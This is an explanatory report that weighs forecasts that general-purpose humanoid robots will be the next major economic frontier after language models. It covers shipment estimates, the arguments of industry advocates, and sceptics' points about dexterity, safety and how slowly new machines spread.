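# Will general-purpose robots be the next major economic frontier after language models? Forecasts, national manufacturing capacity and effects on work

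## What general-purpose robots are and what the forecast claims

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical jobs and switches between them through a change of software, not hardware. Nobody yet sells one that fully meets this definition. Factories instead use industrial robots, usually arms that repeat one job for years. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, showed that a single trained network can handle a wide range of text tasks, and engineers and investors now want the same range from machines that lift, sort and assemble.

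The forecast associated with that effort is that cheap robots able to do many kinds of manual work will be the next large source of economic value after language models, and that the countries able to manufacture them will lead. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese maker Unitree Robotics, compares the industry with electric vehicles a decade ago and calls it "a trillion-yuan battlefield waiting to be claimed". The quotation comes from *Embodied AI*, an April 2026 report by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin.

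### One task or many

The main statistics on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. IFR's *Industrial Robots* follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves in three or more axes and works in an industrial setting. "Multipurpose" means only that people can adapt the machine to a different application, physically altering it if necessary.

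Most of the money spent on adapting a robot to a new task usually goes to physical alterations. The engineers' association IEEE explains in *Industrial robots* that the category includes the arm, its drives and sensors, the controller and the handheld programming unit, but not the gripper at the end of the arm or the fixtures that hold the workpiece. A factory that wants its welding arm to stack boxes therefore needs a new gripper and a new layout as well as a new program. Few factories make these changes, which is why MERICS describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines, even though all of them can in principle be reprogrammed.

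Such an arm repeats a path that an engineer has set in advance, thousands of times a day, without needing to identify what it is holding. This works because fixtures deliver each part to the same spot. In a laundry or a hospital ward, objects don't arrive that way. A towel lands in a different heap each time, and no programmer can specify every heap in advance. The robot has to see and identify the object, choose an action and adjust its grip as the cloth moves.

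A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on many robots and tasks and that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The leading type is the vision-language-action model. According to MERICS, a language model interprets the robot's sensor input, and the system responds with an immediate physical action. Google DeepMind built the first, RT-2, and Nvidia, Stanford and the American robot maker Figure AI have since built their own. Many developers also want a "world model", a learned representation of the robot's surroundings that lets it anticipate the effects of its actions, though MERICS finds the term broad and ill-defined.

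When the model falls short, a person often steers the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. Operators sometimes do this to finish the job and sometimes to record movements as training data. Teleoperation makes it hard to tell from a demonstration what a robot can do on its own. MERICS warns that the humanoids in corporate videos seldom act on their own in real time, because someone has either programmed the routine beforehand or is steering the robot.

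The trade association IFR is cautious. Its *Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes the goal as general-purpose robots modelled on human movement. The text of the accompanying position paper, in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, adds that some humanoids move with agility and others cope with cognitive challenges, but none yet does both. IFR considered humanoids with one dedicated purpose much closer to deployment. This is awkward for the forecast because a single-purpose humanoid competes with ordinary robot arms that already do one job well.

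### Bodies and makers

Most of the money and attention goes to humanoid robots, which have two arms and a roughly human body and stand on legs or wheels. The argument for this shape is that buildings, tools and shelves already fit people. Legs let a robot climb stairs, but wheels give it a steadier base, and some makers prefer them for factory work. The Chinese firm Galbot, for example, launched a wheeled two-armed model for heavy loads in January 2026. Four-legged robots mostly carry sensors. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes one searching simulated rubble at a Beijing trade fair in August. Without an arm, such a robot can inspect things but not handle them, so it matters little to a forecast about manual work.

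The largest humanoid makers are Chinese. AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree are well ahead of Galbot, UBTech and Leju Robotics. Their best-known American rivals are Figure AI, Boston Dynamics and Tesla, which makes the Optimus robot.

### Three ways to test the claim

"Next frontier" is a vague term, and people on both sides of the dispute tend to choose the measure that suits them. Three measures make it specific: yearly revenue from robots compared with that from language models, the share of physical work that robots do, and robots' contribution to economic growth.

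Revenue is the easiest measure to observe. It should include rent as well as sales, because many customers pay for robots by the month. Renting is already the dominant business model in the United States for robots that move goods, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries an IFR press release. The market-research firm IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue at about $440 million for 2025, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, expects about $1.6 billion for 2026, as TechRepublic reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of ordinary industrial robots at $16.7 billion. Humanoid revenue would have to grow about tenfold from the 2026 forecast to match that, and language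 models are already a bigger business than industrial robots.

The share of physical work done by robots is harder to measure, because one robot does not necessarily do as much work as one person. The useful unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of robot time needed to produce what one person produces in an hour. MERICS quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, one human-equivalent hour takes two hours of robot time. Counting each robot as one worker therefore overstates the work robots do, unless they also run nights and weekends.

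Growth is the most demanding measure. It is the number of percentage points the robots add to the yearly growth of an economy's output, so measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. A robot adds little if it takes over a job someone was already doing cheaply, and more if it does work for which no worker was available.

The three can diverge, and already have. In the first half of 2026 humanoid shipments rose 432% from a year earlier while revenue rose 323%, according to IDC figures reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Revenue grew more slowly because prices fell. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, calculated from the same data that the average price of a humanoid dropped from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. If prices keep falling, robots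 could do a great deal of work for modest revenue, and the gain would go mostly to the people who use them. The situation in 2026 is closer to the reverse, in which makers can earn good money from laboratories and exhibition halls with robots that do hardly any work.

### How many robots there are

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, puts the number of ordinary industrial robots in use at 5 million, up 9% in a year and more than double the total seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, well over half of them in China.

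Outside the factory, IFR counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to LiveNews.co.nz. The figure comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. IFR also announced 24% growth, but in the same release it strongly discouraged comparing one year's report with another's. Households bought about 34 million consumer robots as well, mainly simple domestic machines, which nobody counts as general-purpose.

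Humanoids are very few compared with these numbers, and counts of them differ. For 2025 the lowest is IFR's, about 7,000. IFR counts robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in a place designed for people, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Legs are optional, and consumer and military models are excluded. IFR also counts only full-size machines, taller than 140 centimetres. The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). MERICS gives 12,800 for China alone, about 90% of world production, which implies some 14,000 worldwide. IDC's figure, reported by CGTN, is 18,000.

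Height explains much of IFR's low number. AgiBot shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year by IDC's count, and only 1,300 were full-size. Height does not explain why IDC's total is 5,000 higher than Omdia's, because the two firms agree almost exactly on AgiBot, so they must differ on the other makers. About 15,000 is a fair middle figure for 2025.

There are five counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026, and the largest is more than double the smallest. Three come from the research firms Smart Analytics Global, IDC, and Counterpoint, which published its count in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The other two come from Chinese industry bodies and cover only Chinese makers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites the count by China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and Tao and Zhang cite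 the count by an industry committee that calls itself the Committee of 100.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Whose robots | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | all makers | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | all makers | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | all makers | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |
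| Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers | – | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | Chinese makers | – | – | – |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows where the research firms disagree. IDC has the highest total of the three despite the lowest figure for Unitree, because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the others. The firms' growth rates imply that their totals were close a year earlier, at between about 4,700 and 5,600 units for the first half of 2025. The most likely reason for the wider gap now is the small, cheap humanoid for private buyers, which 凤凰网 reports is shipping in China through online shops. Whether to count these toy-sized companions as humanoid robots is a judgment call that changes the totals by thousands. The two industry bodies may be using an even broader definition. They also have an interest in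 a big number, so the research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer to use.

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, and customers in China bought about 78%. Both figures come from IDC data. Koetsier reports the first, and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports the second but describes it as the share that China shipped. The difference means that Chinese makers sold at least 17% of the world total, a little over 4,000 robots, to buyers abroad. Smart Analytics Global's data show a similar gap, with Chinese vendors accounting for more than 97% of supply and Chinese customers for more than 85% of demand.

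### Who buys humanoids

Most buyers want robots for purposes other than labour. According to IDC figures reported by 凤凰网, research and education, stage shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres together took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. The education market is spreading from universities to vocational colleges and ordinary schools, and companies in China rent out AgiBot's small X2 model as entertainment. The data-collection centres run robots through tasks to produce training data for better robots, so their orders are in effect research spending. These orders are stronger evidence that governments believe the forecast than that it is coming true. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, made a similar point to Reuters about 2025 sales, many of which went to research institutions or companies gathering data.

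TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), the source of the 19,100 total, seems to contradict this. It puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. That share is probably so high because "commercial" includes entertainment, such as firms that hire out dancing robots. Counterpoint Research, which uses narrower categories, attributes more than 60% of its count to entertainment, data production and research combined, about 19% to service and guidance (shop assistants, unmanned pharmacies), 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

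Each factory has only a small number of robots, and most of what they do is still trial work. Carmakers, the most eager early adopters, have "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants", Bieller told Reuters. According to MERICS, UBTech's Walker robots check quality, sort materials and do simple assembly in electric-vehicle plants, and Kepler Robotics' K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms.

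Counterpoint's shares give a rough estimate of the second measure. Manufacturing and logistics took 18% of some 22,000 robots, or about 4,000 machines. If all of them worked a full shift at half human speed, as UBTech's founder reports, they would replace about 2,000 people, or about 6,000 if they ran around the clock. By comparison, China alone has nearly 300 million migrant workers.

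## The case that robots are the next frontier

Replacing a few thousand workers with humanoids would not amount to an economic frontier, so the forecast depends on what happens next. Proponents argue that language models are making thinking work cheap, which leaves physical work as the scarce input, and that the methods that worked for language also work for movement. They expect a machine that can do many jobs to sell in the millions, spreading its development cost over far more units than a single-task machine could. They also argue that demand already exists, because workforces are shrinking in China, Japan, South Korea and Europe, and that robots can help build more robots.

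Hardly anyone argues for all five points. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, come closest, and both have a large financial stake in the outcome. Bankers, investors and a few researchers who don't sell robots make the remaining arguments.

### Cheap thinking, scarce hands

The economic argument starts from work that needs two inputs, such as design and construction. If software can design a warehouse in an afternoon, builders become the bottleneck, and an extra hour of their time is worth more than before. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. That elasticity is low here, because software is a poor substitute for bricklayers.

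Advocates usually make the case in public by pointing to the size of the physical economy. Huang argued in May 2026 that software had barely touched a $50 trillion industrial economy of factories, warehouses and roads (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang on why ‘agentic’ will rewire a $50 trillion economy*, 2026). He expects plants where robots run the production line, other robots manage them, and "the entire factory is a robot". Goldman Sachs bankers made a similar point in June, when they estimated that software accounts for less than 0.5% of world output, leaving "the other 99.5%" to AI (Axios, *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy*, 2026). Mark Sorrell, who heads the bank's industrials business, said many people expect production lines in ten years to rely on far more robots than workers.

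These numbers make the opportunity for robots look bigger than it is. Goldman's 99.5% includes law firms, schools and banks, where people mostly think and talk and language models have a head start. Huang's $50 trillion is the size of the whole industrial economy, and a robot maker can charge only for what its machines save or add. Software has also been in factories for decades, inside those 5 million industrial robots.

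The scarcity argument is better because it explains why physical work would become more valuable. But electricians and plumbers would gain first, through higher pay. The argument applies to robots only if someone can build one that does an electrician's job.

### From words to movement

Language models are versatile because they are trained on enormous amounts of text. Developers of robot foundation models are trying the same approach with camera footage and recorded movements. Some of them use Nvidia's tools to build general robot "brains" that should let any robot master a new task with minimal retraining, according to The Robot Report.

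Huang's argument for robots starts with video generation. In 老虎资讯综合's *Nvidia Wants To Run The World's Robots. China Is An Eager Customer* (2026), he recalled that since software can already generate a clip of a hand picking up a glass, he asked himself, "why can't I cause a robot to do the same?" The idea is that a network able to produce convincing footage must have learned something about how hands and glasses move, so in principle it then only needs to output motor commands instead of pixels.

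Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in July 2026 that the Optimus robot uses the same strategy as the company's self-driving cars, "pixels in, controls out" (AllMind, 2026). He said one reason for its human shape is that a robot built like a person can learn by watching people. Tesla plans to train Optimus on footage of its factory workers and on internet video, and a dedicated team adds a smaller number of careful demonstrations. Later, many robots would practise tasks and learn from their successes and failures.

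Both analogies leave out the difficulty of handling objects. A driver uses only a few controls and tries not to hit anything, while a robot hand has many joints to control and has to touch things. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that move one joint. Video is poor training data for handling objects because it shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

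Huang's statements on timing have moved quickly. In 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. In his keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026 he said it was nearly here, while Nvidia's press release for the same event quoted him as saying it "is here" (Fortune, 2026). In a statement carried in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he named robotaxis among the first to benefit.

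His colleague Deepu Talla, who heads robotics at Nvidia, was more cautious in November. He told reporters in Seoul that self-driving cars and the mobile robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses have reached early commercial use, and that installations of the mobile robots rose about tenfold in a year. But he said precise work with five fingers still needs considerable research because the robot's "brain" isn't good enough yet (권, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*). Nvidia profits from optimism about robots, so Talla's caution deserves more weight than Huang's slogan.

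Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing, who talks of a trillion-yuan battlefield, made a similar admission at the World Robot Conference. According to 刘 (2026), in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, he said factories haven't widely adopted robots because the machines are less efficient than people and cope badly with new situations.

### One machine for many customers

SCB 10X's *Why Robotics May Finally Scale* (2026) says that the engineering behind traditional automation serves one narrow task, so the factory that commissions it pays the full cost. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) argues that the robotics industry stayed small "because we never achieved general-purpose robotics". SCB 10X and Activant are both investors.

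General-purpose robots are attractive because the cost of developing their software can be spread over many units. If the software costs $1 billion to develop, it adds $1 million to the cost of each robot when 1,000 are made, but only $1,000 when a million are made. On a January 2026 call transcribed by MarketBeat (2026), Musk said Tesla was converting the part of its Fremont plant that made the Model S and Model X, with a long-term goal of making one million Optimus robots a year.

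Higher production volume should also make the hardware cheaper. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and assumes that cost falls 20% each time production doubles. Ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000, and he thinks an hour of the robot's time would eventually cost less than $1. His starting figure already looks too high, since the average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, though that average includes many small machines.

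Todd also uses weight to estimate how fast factories could make robots. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing some 1,500 kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so even if converting the plants wasted half their capacity, they could make around a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. A commenter whose reply Todd reprints thinks this is far too quick. The commenter expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, because parts must come through layers of suppliers and each robot's many precise joints are slow to calibrate. The commenter is probably right that weight is a bad guide, since a kilogram of robot hand is much harder to make than a kilogram of car door.

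Robot costs fall only after buyers arrive in large numbers, but most buyers will wait until the robots are cheap and useful. Solar panels and batteries got past this problem through subsidies and small early markets, so robots could too. Even a machine that works can spread slowly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker recalls a robot company whose hardware worked fine. Six years later the company was far bigger but still not everywhere. The speaker suspects that repairs, upkeep by human staff and thin margins held it back.

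### Fewer workers

The consultancy Roland Berger makes the demographic case for robots in *Humanoid robots* (2026). It expects working-age populations in regions short of labour to fall by up to 22% by 2050, and says workers are increasingly unwilling to accept harsh conditions in production. It projects that an hour of a humanoid's work will cost $2, but concedes that humanoids have very few productive uses today.

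The demographic argument is the best-founded part of the case. Most of the people who will be of working age in 2050 are already alive, so demographers have little to guess. But the argument is easy to overstate. A 22% fall in the working-age population over roughly 25 years is about 1% a year, and manufacturers have often raised output per worker faster than that with ordinary machines.

Japan's shortage of workers gave companies a strong reason to want general-purpose robots, but it wasn't enough to produce them. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2017) noted that the country's population had been declining since 2010 and that its labour force might shrink by as much as a fifth over 50 years. At the time, Japan already had one of the largest robotics industries in the world and humanoids on the market. Almost a decade later, most of the world's humanoids still go to laboratories,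 exhibitions and data-collection centres.

### Robots that make robots

In Cheeky Pint's *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*, Musk calls humanoid robots an "infinite money glitch", meaning that they can make more of themselves. A manufacturer that wants to double its output normally has to hire people and build another plant. If robots build and staff the new plant, each batch of robots helps to produce the next.

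Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could direct a scale-up two to ten times faster than any in history. One commenter replying to *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong expected a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière think the effect would eventually be crucial but would start only after companies had put many capable robots to work, so they leave it out of their production estimates.

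### How much each of them claims

"Frontier" can refer to two forecasts. The weaker is that robots will be the next large market. The stronger is that they will matter more than language models, whether measured by revenue, share of work done or economic growth.

Musk told investors in January 2025 that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue in the long run, according to Fortune (2025). That is twice what Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts for the entire humanoid market in 2050. On a call in July 2026, he said Optimus would be "the biggest product ever", but also that no humanoid can yet do generalised tasks, that the online demonstrations are pre-programmed or remote-controlled, and that Optimus has no existing supply chain to draw on. He had aimed to build several thousand Optimus robots in 2025, but in July 2026 he was still saying that production would start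 soon.

Huang's revenue forecast is modest, though he sounds as bold as Musk. Fortune (2025) reports that he sees "physical AI", his term for AI in machines such as robots and cars, as the next and final wave of the technology. He said much the same to shareholders in June 2026 (中国经营报, *黄仁勋称物理AI是下一波增长浪潮*, 2026). A month later, 量子位's *黄仁勋：不玩𝕏是我太内向，现在为AI必须站出来* (2026) summarized an interview with him as a forecast that robots would be Nvidia's next $100 billion market. Physical AI brings Nvidia about $10 billion a year, and he expects that to grow tenfold within a decade, to about a third of the $303 billion in revenue Nvidia had over the four quarters to July 2026. That figure would include revenue from cars, which Huang expects to be the first robots with a large market, so his forecast supports only the weak version for general-purpose robots.

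Morgan Stanley's analysts also accept the weak version of the claim. Adam Jonas, who leads the bank's research on carmakers, expects robot adoption to be slow until the mid-2030s and faster after that.

### Who has money at stake

ABB, Fanuc, AgiBot, Figure AI and many other companies build on Nvidia's technology, according to NVIDIA (2026), so Nvidia earns money whichever of them wins. It also earns money during development, because developers spend part of their investment on chips and computers, whether or not the robots ever work well. One Nvidia executive put investment in humanoids at $20 billion. Huang therefore has an interest in many companies attempting to build robots, but he doesn't need them all to succeed.

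Tesla needs Optimus, its humanoid robot, to succeed. It expects to spend more than $25 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, part of it for Optimus production. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was flat at $28.05 billion and its operating income fell 56% as spending on AI and Optimus rose, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026). Musk also has a personal stake. On an earnings call a year earlier, he promoted humanoid robots and asked investors to back his trillion-dollar pay package, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Profit Tumbles as Costs Undermine Record EV Sales* (2025).

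Goldman Sachs earns fees from the deals its bankers predicted, Morgan Stanley sells research and financial services to investors, and Roland Berger advises companies that might enter the robotics business. Todd and Epoch AI do not sell robots.

### What follows from the argument

Labour shortages and shrinking workforces are reasons to want capable robots, but they don't show that such robots can be built. Mass production and robots that make robots matter only once customers want the machines for work. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the methods of language modelling carry over to movement, which only experiments can settle.

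Huang says the breakthrough is here, and Musk says Optimus will be the first robot to achieve it, but both have products to sell. The researchers without a product mostly take the breakthrough as a premise. Todd stresses that he is considering a scenario in which robots "can truly substitute for human jobs", and he describes today's machines as barely as dexterous as a toddler, though improving rapidly. Denain and Rivière suppose a large leap in ability and then ask how quickly factories could respond. This work is useful for estimating how large demand would be and how soon the robots could arrive, but it doesn't independently confirm that the leap is coming.

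The weak version requires less capable robots. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of humanoids in 2050 to do repetitive, simple and structured work. A robot that reliably did a few dozen such jobs would have a market even if it couldn't learn every job on request. But it would have to cost less than ordinary robot arms, which do that kind of work well.

The strong version of this case requires nearly everything to go right. Hundreds of millions of robots would have to do most manual tasks for less than people earn, and the industry would have to overtake language models that keep improving in the meantime. Even then, the comparison would be unclear because a robot's control network is often built on a language model, so an analyst could credit the same software revenue to either industry.

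None of the five points supports the other half of the forecast, that the countries able to manufacture robots will lead. They would lead only if robot makers kept most of the gains, which might instead go to the factories, hospitals and households that use the robots.

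## The case that robots will come late or stay a smaller market

Like Wang Xingxing, Tang Wenbin, who runs the Chinese robotics company Yuanli Lingji, admits that the machines fall short. "The robots' IQ is too low," he told an industry panel in March 2026. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working." Reuters quoted him in an August investigation, which SigmaLive republished as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*. Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that Chinese firms build excellent hardware, but that the robots aren't intelligent enough for general-purpose work.

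Tang's remarks deserve attention because people seldom criticise their own industry in public. But his company specialises in AI for robots, so he benefits if customers decide that intelligence is what robots lack. His diagnosis is also fairly hopeful, because robots that lack only better software could improve quickly. A worker at a subsidised training centre in Liuzhou, where humanoids do simple tasks at 20% of human speed, thinks they might catch up with people in two or three years. Other sceptics point to obstacles that better software alone won't remove.

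### Skilled hands need touch

Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, first at MIT and then at Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of them to factories. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid makers he criticises.

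Brooks argues that the speech, image and text data used to train neural networks was never raw, contrary to what advocates assume when they expect the same methods to work for movement. For speech recognition, engineers cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture. Language models receive text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English. In each case people had already found a way to record the signal so that someone far away could understand it, but nobody has done this for touch.

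A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers numbed her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes four times as long.

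Most robots learn without a sense of touch. Figure AI, like Tesla, relies heavily on video of people working, and remote operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, guesses that robots trained by demonstration are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel. Jia Baoxiong of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence independently identifies the same difficulty. He told Reuters that the problem has moved from the last ten centimetres to the last centimetre, or even millimetre.

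Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn to choose each movement from what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may improve markedly.

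The best reply is that experts made the same mistake about language. Many, including Brooks, expected that a machine would need experience of the world before it could use words well, but language models learned to do so without it. One reader of his essay asked whether enough video could do for robot hands what text did for language. A weakness of this comparison is that text contains nearly everything a reader needs, while video doesn't record the forces a hand applies. The same reader doubted that anyone could gather as much data on dexterity as the internet holds in text.

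The match test offers a better argument for the optimists. The woman did light the match, using sight and whatever feeling remained in the rest of her hand and arm. A robot with crude force sensors might likewise manage many jobs slowly, and a slow machine that works all night can still be worth buying. Brooks disagrees, saying that robots trained by current methods won't learn the tasks at all, even slowly. His example is reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object by feel, where a camera is no help.

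But Brooks objects to a training method, which engineers can change. A team led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT has attached a robot hand to a glove-like device. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the resistance at their joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data. If such devices work at scale, the lack of touch data will only have delayed skilled robots.

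### Falls and safety

Brooks also worries that walking humanoids could badly injure people nearby when they fall. A humanoid keeps its balance with powerful motors that push hard against the ground when it starts to tip. If it falls anyway, the energy from those motors goes into its legs, which swing freely.

The danger from a falling robot rises steeply with its size. A robot twice as large in every dimension has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors must supply at least eight times the energy to keep it upright. For a robot 50% larger, the figure is about 3.4 times. The energy of a fall grows even faster, increasing sixteenfold when size doubles, because the robot is eight times as heavy and its weight is twice as high off the ground. Mingling safely with small humanoids at trade fairs is therefore little evidence that full-size ones are safe, and Brooks advises staying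 at least three metres from a large robot while it walks.

Many makers have moved to lighter robots. These can't carry much, and they can't steady an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids to do. Emergency stops are also difficult, because safety standards require industrial robots to have a button that cuts power to the motors, and a balancing robot may collapse when someone presses it. Rethink solved a similar problem in its robot arms with a circuit that turned the motors into brakes when the power went off. Brooks thinks something comparable might work for legs, but says nobody has invented it yet.

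A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, replied to him on the essay's page. The commenter wrote that factories already fence robots off from workers and that humanoids can start behind fences too. Work on extending the safety standards to humanoids is under way, and the commenter expected a robot that could safely work outside the fence within 24 months. Fences would make humanoids safe enough for factories, but they also remove much of the reason for the human shape, because the owner of an area without people can lay it out for any kind of machine.

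Wheeled robots are steadier than legged ones and suit most workplaces better. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) finds that vendors and early customers increasingly prefer wheeled humanoids for industrial work.

### Human shape or special tool

IFR expects humanoids to complement existing robots without replacing them. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association, quoted by SigmaLive, says factory managers care most about reliability and uptime, and that conventional arms usually beat humanoids on both. The carmaker Geely tried UBTech humanoids at its Ningbo factory on jobs such as sorting materials and moving boxes, but it still uses arms and automated vehicles for every key task on the line. Xiaomi says it has automated 91% of assembly at its Beijing car plant and is training humanoids for jobs such as fitting nuts. The jobs left in a plant like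 that are probably the hardest to automate, and humanoids would have to start with them.

Companies can also change the work to suit a simple machine, and those that can redesign their parcels have little need for robot hands with fingers. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction-cup grippers have developed together, because a suction cup can pick up a soft parcel faster than any other robot hand.

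Supporters of humanoids reply that nobody will redesign everything to suit specialised machines. Figure AI's chief executive says the choice is between millions of specialised robot types and a single humanoid that does millions of tasks. Many jobs are too small to justify the cost of a dedicated machine. IFR accepts that a human form could be an advantage in places built for people, and Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, sees potential for humanoids in homes and care facilities.

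Robots are furthest from being useful in homes and elder care. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says that no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around nearly every American home, with its steps and clutter. He also knows of no robot that can repeatedly help an elderly person with even one physical task, such as washing. In Beijing, one cleaning service sends a robot that sorts shoes and folds clothes, but a human cleaner comes too. A customer told Fortune (2026) that the robot was "amazing" to watch but not very efficient, and too big for a small house.

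Some of the more practical robots are only partly humanoid. Galbot has put robots into pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. They have a head, a torso and arms, but they roll on a wheeled base and pick up boxes with a gripper and a suction cup. Galbot says they take about a minute per item and succeed more than 95% of the time. At 95%, a robot working continuously would fail about once every twenty minutes, so someone has to be nearby.

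Brooks expects most of the industry to move to robots with wheels, simple grippers and one to three arms, which people will still call humanoids. That would be bad for companies that have bet on legs and five-fingered hands. It would matter less to the forecast, which depends on robots being able to switch jobs, not on their shape. But if each kind of job ends up with its own kind of body, makers will produce fewer of each model and lose part of the saving from mass production.

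### How long machines take to spread

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, at a plant in New Jersey, to lift hot metal out of a die-casting machine, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Factories took another 64 years to reach the 5 million robots they use today.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that slow adoption is normal. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the whole economy, such as household electricity and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of use at scale to do so. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

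Most of this time goes into work that a demonstration doesn't involve. A factory has to get the robot working reliably on its own line, then do the same at other sites with different layouts. Managers have to rearrange the floor, train the staff who will work beside the machine, and find someone to repair it. Many managers wait to see how well the robots work for the first buyers. For humanoids, Interact Analysis says the industry still needs safety standards, a route to certification and suitable insurance.

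The number of industrial robots in use took about 57 years to approach 2.5 million, then more than doubled in the next seven. IFR says that easier programming and integration are now lowering the cost of installing robots and bringing in new kinds of customer. A capable general-purpose robot would go further, because it is meant to fit into a workplace as it stands. It would still need certification, and staff would still have to learn to work with it, but the owner could skip much of the rebuilding.

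One reader told Brooks that new technologies now spread faster than they used to. He replied that every generation believes its own time is different, which is a fair warning but doesn't show that the reader is wrong. His January scorecard includes a counterexample in SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose cumulative launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, a rate Brooks puts at 38% a year. He calls this very high for any complex technology and admits that he didn't foresee it.

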